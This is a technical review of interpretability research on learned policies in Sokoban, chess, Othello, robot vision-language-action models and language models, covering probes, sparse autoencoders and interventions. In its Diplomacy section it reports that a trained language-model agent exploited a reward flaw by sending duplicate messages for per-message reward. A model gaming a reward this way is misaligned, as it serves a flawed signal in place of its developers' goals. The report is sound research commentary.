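| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes for the agent's direction and for the next box predict fairly well, but changing the activations they read rarely changes the agent's actions. So a quantity can be easy to read from a network but have little effect on behaviour. The failed interventions do not prove that these quantities have no effect, because the researchers changed the activations at only one square, and the rest of the grid still held the old plan.

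*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses probes and interventions, and finds signs that Sokoban agents with differently arranged layers represent planned moves too.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on the 32 channels at each square. They found interpretable features, but each one was already present in a single channel. The SAE features for actions had F1 scores 5.9% lower on average than those of the best channels. An ideal dictionary could have copied those channels, so the shortfall comes from the SAE, not the network.

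In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network without probes or dictionaries. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and labelled 75 of them. Most of these are path channels. For example, a box-right channel is active at each square from which the agent will later push a box to the right, so a person can read the plan directly from the activation map.

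They tested the labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier time steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's moves. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, about the same as the box probe's best result. Edits to the agent channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Edits to four channels near the end of the network worked in 99.7% of cases, but those channels represent only the next action, so editing them is close to editing the output.

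Because the channels were readable, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues could understand the weights too. Small filters extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative activations at walls stop the extension. The researchers found similar filters in four other networks. They then multiplied the path-extending filters by 1.4 because they thought stronger filters would keep longer paths stable. The agent solved a 40-by-40 level after this change, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

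## What do these features reveal in chess and Othello networks?

A researcher who thinks a channel in a Sokoban network means "a box will move right here" can test that label against the agent's later moves. Chess and Othello allow many more such tests. A short program can check whether a knight is pinned (unable to move without exposing its king) or whether a player could lose the queen next move, so a researcher can compare a feature with the truth in 100,000 positions. Chess players have also spent centuries naming what matters in a position, and those names give researchers many candidate concepts to test.

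The strongest chess networks compute policy and value as separate outputs from the same layers, so a researcher can test whether a concept affects the choice of move, the estimate of who is winning, or both. In networks that only predict moves, a researcher can test only the effect on the choice of move.

| Network | Training games | What it learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | The moves its own search prefers, and the result |
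| Leela Chess Zero | Games against itself | The same |
| Chess transcript model | 16 million games between people | The next part of the written game record |
| Othello transcript model | 20 million games of random legal moves | The next move |

AlphaZero and Leela were trained with reinforcement learning. The transcript models have a policy in the sense that they give each move a probability, but they have no value function, and their training did not reward winning.

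### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result v between −1 and 1. During play, a tree search uses these outputs to explore continuations before choosing a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied the network without the search to find out whether it had learned concepts that people use, even though it had never seen a human game.

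The researchers defined a concept as any quantity that a program can compute from the position. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an engine that scores a position by adding up human-designed terms such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a side can capture the opponent's queen.

For each concept, they trained linear probes on the activations after each of the network's 20 blocks, at many points during its million training steps. Each block has 16,384 activations, so they penalized the absolute values of each probe's weights to make it rely on few of them. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored them on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

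For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about training step 32,000. After that, they rose over roughly the first ten blocks of the network and then levelled off. Probes on the raw input and on an untrained network did poorly for these concepts, so the probes were not computing the concepts by themselves. The longer first version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that after ten blocks a probe could account for more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's total score.

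That probe's largest errors included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this comes from how the two engines search. Stockfish extends its search until an exchange of pieces is over, so its scoring function doesn't have to account for a recapture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does have to account for one. A low probe score can therefore mean that the network computes something more useful than the human concept.

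A probe can also succeed by detecting a different quantity that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues considered changing the activations to rule this out, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, moving a pinned queen away from an attack removes the threat to the queen but puts its king in check.

The concepts developed similarly in a second training run, but the policies did not always converge. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four fully trained networks assigned about 90% probability to one reply for Black, and the other two assigned nearly as much to a different reply. Strong players consider the replies about equally good. Foster and Dayan decomposed values instead of policies partly to avoid this problem. Concepts that all four networks share can't explain which reply a particular network assigns the most probability.

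### What the value output depends on

To connect the concepts to the value output, McGrath and colleagues fitted

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where each c is the value of a concept in the position. The tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. It also means that an extra piece matters less when a side is already winning easily. If a pawn's weight were 0.2 and a queen's 1.8, being a queen up from an otherwise level position would predict a value of 0.95, and a second extra queen would raise it only to 0.999.

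They first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

They then used six broader Stockfish concepts, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. The weights for material and space (safe squares in the centre) were clearly different from zero by step 2,000. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became clearly different from zero only after step 8,000, and grew substantially from step 32,000 onwards. The weight for imbalance, which scores combinations such as having both bishops, returned to almost zero. Probes could decode imbalance from early blocks but not from the last one, which is consistent with imbalance having no direct role in the value.

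Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, provided a partly independent check on the regression. Before he saw the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. The version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. He thought the main advantage of the version from step 64,000 over the one from step 32,000 was its understanding of king safety. The regression found the same order, with material before king safety.

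The weights don't measure how much of the value these concepts explain, and the main text gives no figure for it. The 75% above is for the reverse task, predicting Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations. Weights can look sensible even when the fit is poor. If a quantity were the sum of material and an unrelated term with nine times the variance, a regression on material would find the correct weight and still explain only 10% of the variation. The concepts also overlap, since a side with more pieces usually has more mobility, so a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the fit. The result is good evidence for the order in which the value came to depend on human concepts, but it doesn't establish that AlphaZero's value function is approximately a sum of six readable parts.

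### Factors that nobody had listed

McGrath and colleagues also applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to each block's activations in 10,000 positions to look for concepts that were not on their list. They treated every square as a separate example and replaced its 256 activations with the amounts of 36 non-negative factors. Each factor can be drawn as a map on the board.

Some of the maps are easy to read. One factor in the first block marks squares that a player's pieces can reach diagonally, up to three squares away and in one direction. A factor in the third block appears to count the opponent's pieces that can move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

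The diagonals are short because each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a bishop's move across the whole board. This also helps explain why probes for threats improve gradually over the early blocks.

There are 720 factors, 36 in each of 20 blocks, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of those in the later blocks. The probes also stopped improving at around the tenth block. People can therefore understand part of how the network works out what is on the board and which pieces can capture which, but much less of how it uses this to choose a move. The unexplained factors may represent concepts that people don't have, or 36 may be the wrong number to use per block.

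### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts in the later layers and tested whether people could learn them. They started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two strong versions of the network disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero's search provides a preferred continuation and several worse ones. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations of a layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for the activations after t moves of a worse line. The method then finds the vector v that minimises

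Σᵢ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The idea is that the preferred line increases some concept that the worse line doesn't. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. In practice, the two sides must differ by a positive margin, because otherwise v = 0 would trivially satisfy every constraint.

"Sparse" here means that v uses few of the layer's activations, not that each example uses few parts. Schut and colleagues found each vector separately, without requiring the vectors to reconstruct the activations together. One position also gives far fewer constraints than the 16,384 activations in the final shared block, so a vector that satisfies the constraints may well be meaningless. The method therefore relies mostly on filtering to remove such vectors.

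The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. Schut and colleagues collected other positions where v separates the preferred line from a worse one, and called these prototypes. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. The student learned much more from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

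The second filter tests for novelty. It rebuilds v from the main directions of the activations in AlphaZero's games, then from those in grandmasters' games, and keeps v only if AlphaZero's directions always give a smaller error. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both filters. However, the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave AlphaZero's directions an advantage. The filter also measures novelty within the network's activations, so it can't rule out that a grandmaster already knows the idea.

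Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
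| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the result is less certain than reported.

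It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. After seeing several surprising solutions, they may have started to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in random positions would have helped, as it did in the test with student networks. Schut and colleagues regard the study as a proof of concept.

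Few studies of learned policies test readability so directly. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's choices without being given names for the concepts, which the researchers themselves struggled to name. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but that description is broad enough to fit many chess games. So people may learn a concept from examples even when nobody can describe it well.

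### Comparing better and worse lines with an SAE

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied a similar comparison to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, but learned a whole dictionary at once. Each example for the sparse autoencoder (SAE) joins the activations from the starting position with those from a later position, which comes from either the best line or a worse one. Poupart divides the features into common features c and differentiating features d, and adds this term to the usual loss:

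‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs stand for the better and worse lines, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first part is zero if the common features are the same for both lines, so these features should describe the shared starting position. The second part is zero if no differentiating feature is active for both lines. Another term trains a probe to tell the better line from the worse one using only the differentiating features.

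Poupart tested whether this worked by training new probes to recognise better lines. Their F1 score was 0.537 with the common features, 0.566 with the differentiating ones and 0.578 with both. (Poupart writes that the common features did better, but the table shows the opposite.) All three scores are poor. If there were equal numbers of better and worse lines, a probe that labelled every line as better would score 0.67. The common features should have been nearly useless for this task, yet they did almost as well as the others, so the split didn't isolate what makes a plan good.

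Poupart describes two hand-picked features. One seems to concern protection. In one position it is active on the king, on a safe square for the king and on the path between them. The other seems to concern rook threats, and is active where a rook could give check or capture a knight. Both labels come from looking at positions where the feature was strongly active. A player would recognise both ideas, but they describe single moves or squares more than plans. Poupart did not steer the features to see whether Leela's moves changed.

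### Scoring dictionaries against the board

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* scores dictionaries for the two transcript models against a fixed list of board properties, instead of relying on hand-picked examples, which can make almost any dictionary look good. For chess, the list includes 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each kind of piece on each square. The models receive only the moves, so they have to infer the board position.

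The paper defines two scores, coverage and reconstruction. Coverage is the F1 score of the single feature that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction uses only the features that detect some property with at least 95% precision. It predicts that a property is present whenever one of its features is active, then compares the predicted board with the real one. The table gives the best results for piece positions.

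| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The untrained networks show that the features depend on what the models learned. The probes show that nearly all the information about the pieces is in the activations, although the SAEs miss some of it.

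Coverage can be much lower than reconstruction when detection of a property is split among several features. Suppose three features each detect a different third of the positions with a knight on f3 and are otherwise inactive. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only one third, for an F1 score of 0.5. Together they detect the knight every time, although no single feature represents the concept.

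Some features involve more than one piece. One is active when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are, and another when a player can answer a check by creating a pin. Many others reflect only superficial properties of the transcript, such as the presence of a certain symbol. Dictionaries with 8,192 features also scored higher for matching the board than those with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on the usual measures, which test how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions with few active features.

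These results are better evidence of how a network represents the state than of how it evaluates it. Both models need the board mainly to predict legal moves, and the Othello model learned from random games, so its training didn't favor good moves over bad ones. The scores also don't transfer directly to AlphaZero, whose input already lists the piece on every square. A feature for a knight on f3 would show little about what AlphaZero had learned. A useful list of features for such a network would need properties that take some calculation, such as whether a capture wins material.

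### Looking several moves ahead

The methods so far describe what is present in the activations at one layer. But a chess move is often good only because of what happens later, and a strong network might calculate some of this before any search. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence that Leela's policy network does this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this analysis to longer sequences of moves.

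Their version of Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads move information between squares. The researchers used puzzles with one winning first move and a known best continuation. They changed a few pieces so this move was no longer best, ran the network on the altered position, and copied one square's activations from that run into the run on the original position. If the probability of the winning move then fell, that square's activations mattered to the choice.

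In the early layers, the squares with altered pieces mattered most, and in the last layers, the square of the first move did. In the middle layers, the square of the upcoming third move (the player's second, since the count includes the opponent's moves) often mattered too. Cruz found similar effects for the fifth move and weaker ones for the seventh. A probe could also predict the seventh move's square better than a probe on a random network could, though not well.

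One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry much of this information from the squares of later moves back to the square of the first. It mattered most when the opponent would capture on the square the player had just moved to and the player would then move elsewhere. The head also responded to this pattern later in the sequence, which suggests a reusable rule rather than a separate one for each move number. It was more important in positions that led to checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other positions.

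As in Sokoban, information that a probe could read did not always affect the choice. Probes could find the squares of the opponent's replies, but replacing the activations at one of these squares had no significant direct effect unless the player also moved there. Cruz notes that the information may act indirectly, through several components at once.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Replacing the activations at the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. Leela therefore seems to represent both lines before it chooses a first move.

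These puzzles show that a list of active features can leave out which moves belong to the same line. Suppose a dictionary contains the features "move to e5 now", "move to d4 now", "mate on g7 later" and "mate on h7 later", and all four are active. The list doesn't show whether the move to e5 prepares the mate on g7 or the one on h7. In Leela, attention between squares seems to connect the moves in a line. When both lines had the pattern that the head in layer 12 responds to, the head moved information within each line but not between them. To recover a plan, a researcher therefore needs to know how the network passes information between features, much as reading the filters in the Sokoban network showed how it extended its paths.

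Cruz can't rule out that these results reflect sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning. The main puzzle set also contained only positions that Leela could solve and weaker networks found difficult, so look-ahead may matter less in ordinary positions.

In real games, much of the calculation happens outside the network. During training, AlphaZero's search ran 800 simulations for each move and could choose a different move from the one the network ranked highest. Schut and colleagues account for this by learning their vectors from lines that the search had compared. But a vector describes the positions along those lines, while the comparison that selected one line is in the search tree, so a dictionary of network activations will not capture it.

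## Do the methods work on robot and language-model agents?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, are harder to study than chess networks. A chess network chooses among a few dozen legal moves, and a short program can check many of the labels that researchers give its features. A VLA's actions are continuous, one attempt at a task can take hundreds of steps, and testing a single feature requires many attempts on a robot or in a simulator. VLAs also learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, which doesn't require a value function. Language-model agents are more like game agents in that developers often train them with reward, but their actions are pieces of text.

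### Sparse autoencoders in robot policies

Most of the robot work uses two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter language model that outputs each movement as seven tokens, each selecting one of 256 bins. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a smaller network, the action expert, that produces several continuous movements at a time. The usual test is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove.

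Four studies from 2026 trained SAEs on such policies. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features that change at key moments of a task and tested what happens without them. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* uses features to predict whether an attempt will succeed. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, also tried to explain the failures. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, compared ordinary VLAs with policies that learn to predict the future as well as act.

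| Study | Policies | Features in each dictionary | Episodes | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5 | 32,768 for OpenVLA; 2,048 and 1,024 for the two parts of π0.5 | 2,000 per policy | Removing one feature lowers OpenVLA's success by 19.2 points | Random features: no drop |
| *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* | OpenVLA | 2,048 | 500 | Failure detection: 0.81 | Dense activations: 0.80 |
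| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5, LingBot-VLA | Four times the layer's width | 600 starting points for OpenVLA | Failure detection in π0.5: 0.991 | Dense activations: 0.988 |
| Mai and colleagues | Seven | A separate dictionary for each policy and type of activation | 2,000 on each of two benchmarks | Predictive features clearest in policies that imagine the future first | Three ordinary VLAs |

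The detection scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5.

### What happens when researchers change a feature

Jin and colleagues first checked whether the policies still work when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations of one layer. π0.5 kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tried, but OpenVLA's fell from 68% to zero at layer 16, even though the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance there. OpenVLA's success rate was only 34.8% even at the last layer, where the least computation remains to amplify an error. A small error can push a token into the wrong bin, and failed attempts typically ended with movements close to zero. The arm then stood still, so the next image looked the same and the policy output the same action again. Explained variance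 is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary preserves a robot's behaviour.

To choose features for testing, they took the gripper's path in each attempt, found the few points that best summarise it, and grouped similar points into events such as grasping or releasing. They then scored each feature by how closely its activation followed a spike, a step up or a step down around an event. The table shows success rates after removing one feature at a time, averaged over the top features in each ranking.

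| Part of the policy | Unchanged | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

For OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity indicated its importance much better than the amount did. In the action expert, the ranking made no difference, since removing any top feature ruined the attempt. This is probably because a feature that is always strongly active adds nearly the same vector to every activation. Removing it would give the rest of the network inputs unlike any it was trained on, whatever the feature represents. Removing features chosen for one task also lowered success on other tasks by nearly as much. Jin and colleagues suggest that the tasks share computations, but general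 damage to the network would produce the same result.

Gentler changes are more informative. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and changing another added 7.2 cm in a different task. Every trial still succeeded. One of the two features came from the random sample, so finding it did not require the event ranking. When a real robot was told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features in the action expert's last layer moved the gripper away from the named chips, but the researchers could not reliably make it approach the other colour.

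Ahmed and colleagues tested features whose labels describe the robot's next movement by holding each feature at a fixed multiple of its highest recorded value. In OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 movements, raising the share of steps in the labelled direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. In π0.5 the effect was equally strong but reversed. The feature for moving along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while random features gave 0.48. A label can therefore predict a movement correctly but be wrong about the effect of steering with the feature. The SAE probably doesn't cause the reversal, because supervised probes for the same movements also find directions that run against the gradient of the action.

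### Detecting failures and explaining them

A detector that estimates the probability of success is estimating a value function with a reward of 1 for finishing the task and no discounting. The activations of a policy trained by imitation may contain enough information to compute this estimate, even though the policy doesn't need it.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* tests this with OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten longest tasks, where 51.6% of the 500 attempts succeeded. The detector is a logistic regression on each SAE feature's average activation over the last 40 steps. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on held-out attempts, compared with 0.80 for dense activations, which shows that the SAE kept the relevant information. But that information may be the task's identity rather than signs of failure, because the activations come from the first layer's image tokens, which reveal the task, and the tasks differ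 greatly in difficulty. On four of the tasks, with success rates of 80%, 56%, 54% and 12%, a detector that used only the task's identity would reach 0.76. The study's baseline always predicts the more common outcome, so it doesn't rule out this explanation, but comparing attempts within each task would test it.

The researchers also tested whether a warning would come in time. They reran the policy from saved simulator states to find the point after which at most about one retry in ten succeeded. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for SAE features and 0.65 for dense activations, with widely overlapping intervals. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures early enough but also went off in 64% of successful attempts. A strict alarm reduced these figures to 33% and 14%.

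Some features were easy to describe. High activation of feature 480 coincided with the robot staying almost still near its target, and 29 of the 30 attempts where the feature was strongest failed. Feature 1578 was strongest while the robot carried an object to a basket, and 28 of the 30 attempts where it was strongest succeeded. That success rate is unsurprising, since a robot carrying the object to the basket has already done most of the task.

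Ahmed and colleagues compared detectors on more policies. Theirs used only features with labels that a person can read.

| Policy and task | Labelled features | Dense activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three LIBERO suites | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
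| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On the real robot, the uncertainty intervals for both detectors include chance performance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so there was little failure to detect. For π0.5 in simulation, the labelled features gave fewer false alarms (3% of successes, compared with 6%) and detected failures sooner, a median of 10 steps after they began instead of 25.

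Sparse features therefore reduce accuracy only slightly and seldom improve it much, so their value depends on the explanations they provide. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, the system attributes the failure to a premature decision to close rather than an error in locating the bowl. A language model that wrote such diagnoses from the feature record identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a mechanical rule using the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the limited list of concepts. Also, an inactive feature is weak evidence that the policy lacks the information, because an SAE's encoder can miss weak features. On the real robot, a linear probe could read every concept from the activations.

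### General features or memories of episodes

A feature for "the gripper is about to close" is useful only if it works in new scenes. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study by Swann and colleagues in which most features of π0.5 and OpenVLA were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one feature in ten was general, and for OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. Swann and colleagues had averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame before training the SAE. This average mixes the gripper with the table and the background, so the SAE may reconstruct it most easily by learning what each scene looks like. Jin and colleagues report that Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that processing each token separately was essential for preserving a VLA's actions.

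Ahmed and colleagues trained the SAE on separate tokens and chose labels from a fixed list. They accepted a label only if its precision was at least 90% in held-out episodes. For OpenVLA, those episodes included new starting positions and a task absent from the SAE's training data. Features for movements and for states such as "bowl grasped" passed this test, while no single neuron, random direction or feature from an untrained copy of the policy did. When they retrained the SAE from a different random start, 81–83% of the labelled features reappeared.

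The two results are compatible because Ahmed and colleagues showed that general features exist, while Swann and colleagues estimated what share of the dictionary they make up. A dictionary of 16,384 features, the size used for OpenVLA, could contain a hundred general features and thousands tied to particular scenes. The held-out task also came from the same suite as the training tasks, so the test provides little evidence about other kitchens or robots.

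Mai and colleagues divide features into three kinds. Memorised features belong to particular episodes or objects, reactive features describe what is happening now, such as grasping, across many episodes, and predictive features carry information about later states or actions. The researchers labelled a sample by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest from seven statistics, including how many episodes a feature appears in and how well its direction matches later activations. Predictive features were clearest in the policy that generates an imagined future before choosing an action.

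That finding partly follows from the training setup, because one of the SAEs for that policy was trained on the policy's imagined futures. Matching later activations is also an imperfect measure, because a robot's surroundings change slowly and a feature that only describes the present will often match the near future too. Steering would be a better test. For example, researchers could change a feature for a future state and see whether the robot prepares for it.

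### What changed as a language model learned Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the language model Qwen3-235B to play it. GRPO raises the probability of attempts that earn more reward than the average of their group. Two training runs, one successful and one not, produced 6,400 game records of about 50,000 tokens each. Most of the analysis used 900 records from the successful run.

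Yan and colleagues fed the records to a different model, Gemma 3, and applied an existing SAE with a dictionary of 262,000 features to that model's activations instead of the trained agent's. The features therefore describe the text that the agent wrote, not how the agent computed it. One practical advantage is that the same dictionary applies to every stage of training. The researchers looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training, had a language model describe them, and grouped similar ones.

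One group showed that the agent, which played France, increasingly wrote in the style of Napoleon. Another exposed a flaw in the reward. The agent earned 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases, so it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing, so the habit had apparently spread to a similar action. In the unsuccessful run, a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game failed to develop. The two runs differed on this feature from step 6, but their rewards did not separate until step 9. Someone who knew to count calls to the phase-ending tool might have had the same warning.

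Yan and colleagues tested the descriptions in two user studies and with language-model judges. In the first study, three experts rated 54 descriptions for helpfulness. In the second, 32 people judged which of two excerpts came from later in training, with or without a description as a hint, and gave 277 answers in total. The language-model judges did a similar task.

| Source of the description | Experts' helpfulness rating | Descriptions that significantly helped the judges |
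|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries of the games | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of SAE features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |

The experts' favourites were therefore the least useful to the judges. Results for people were mixed. A description of how the agent divides the map into "your area" and "my area" raised their accuracy by 52 points, and one about imperial role-play raised it by 35. The description "switches to foreign languages" helped the judges by 34 points but lowered people's accuracy by 28. This was partly because people saw only two short excerpts at a time, and several of these pairs contained no foreign language, so a description that is true across thousands of games may have misled them.

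The researchers then added ten of the discovered behaviours to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report ten games per condition and a significant difference (t = 2.91, p = 0.006), but these statistics are consistent with 20 games per condition. With ten, the reported averages and spreads give t = 2.06 and a p-value slightly above 0.05. The comparison also lacked a control prompt with other strategic advice of similar length. The experiment therefore suggests that some of the behaviours are good strategy, but it can't show that the features explain why the trained agent improved.

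### Signals that track expected reward

Finding out whether a language model computes anything like a value requires looking at its own activations. One target is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the Bellman error for a single observed step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It is positive when a step turns out better than expected, much like the response of dopamine neurons to an unexpected reward.

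Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B three simple tasks to learn within a prompt. In SAEs trained on the model's activations, they found features that closely matched TD errors, although the model had only learned to predict the next token. Intervening on these features confirmed that the model's computation of TD errors and Q-values depended on them. This is good evidence that the model computes values, but the values concern a small task inside the prompt, not how well the model's own answer is going.

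In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value estimates inside language models. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. They trained a small neural network to predict this value from one layer's activations. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons, which they call "value neurons", were enough for about the same accuracy. They used a similar procedure to find "dopamine neurons", which predict how much each paragraph of a solution raises or lowers the chance of success.

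The value neurons are modest predictors when the model has seen only the question. Their average AUROC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all neurons and 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, question length outperformed the value neurons on both benchmarks, so some of their signal may reflect how hard the question looks. By the end of the answer, their AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

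Setting value neurons to zero made a 7-billion-parameter model much worse at mathematics. The model normally solved 75.2% of a set of problems. Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero and did this for each of four layers. Average accuracy was 20.3% when they chose value neurons and 74.6% when they chose random ones. They also tested factual questions for one of the layers, and accuracy on those hardly changed. They take this as tentative evidence that the neurons are specific to reward, but warn that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

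Another explanation is that longer answers give the damage more chances to cause an error. Suppose the damage causes a fatal error at 0.2% of tokens. A five-token factual answer would then avoid one 99% of the time, but a 350-token solution only about half the time. Damage to any function the model uses throughout a calculation could produce the same contrast. A fairer test would use short reasoning problems and long answers that require only recall.

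### A prediction of reward need not be a value function in use

Xu and colleagues motivate their search with an equation for an ideal policy that balances reward against randomness:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a, and τ sets the amount of randomness. They suggest that a capable policy may therefore encode values. But the equation contains only the difference between Q and V. Suppose two possible continuations have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy problem, and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. With τ = 0.1, the policy chooses the better continuation 73% of the time in both cases. So a model can choose well between continuations without representing its overall chance of success.

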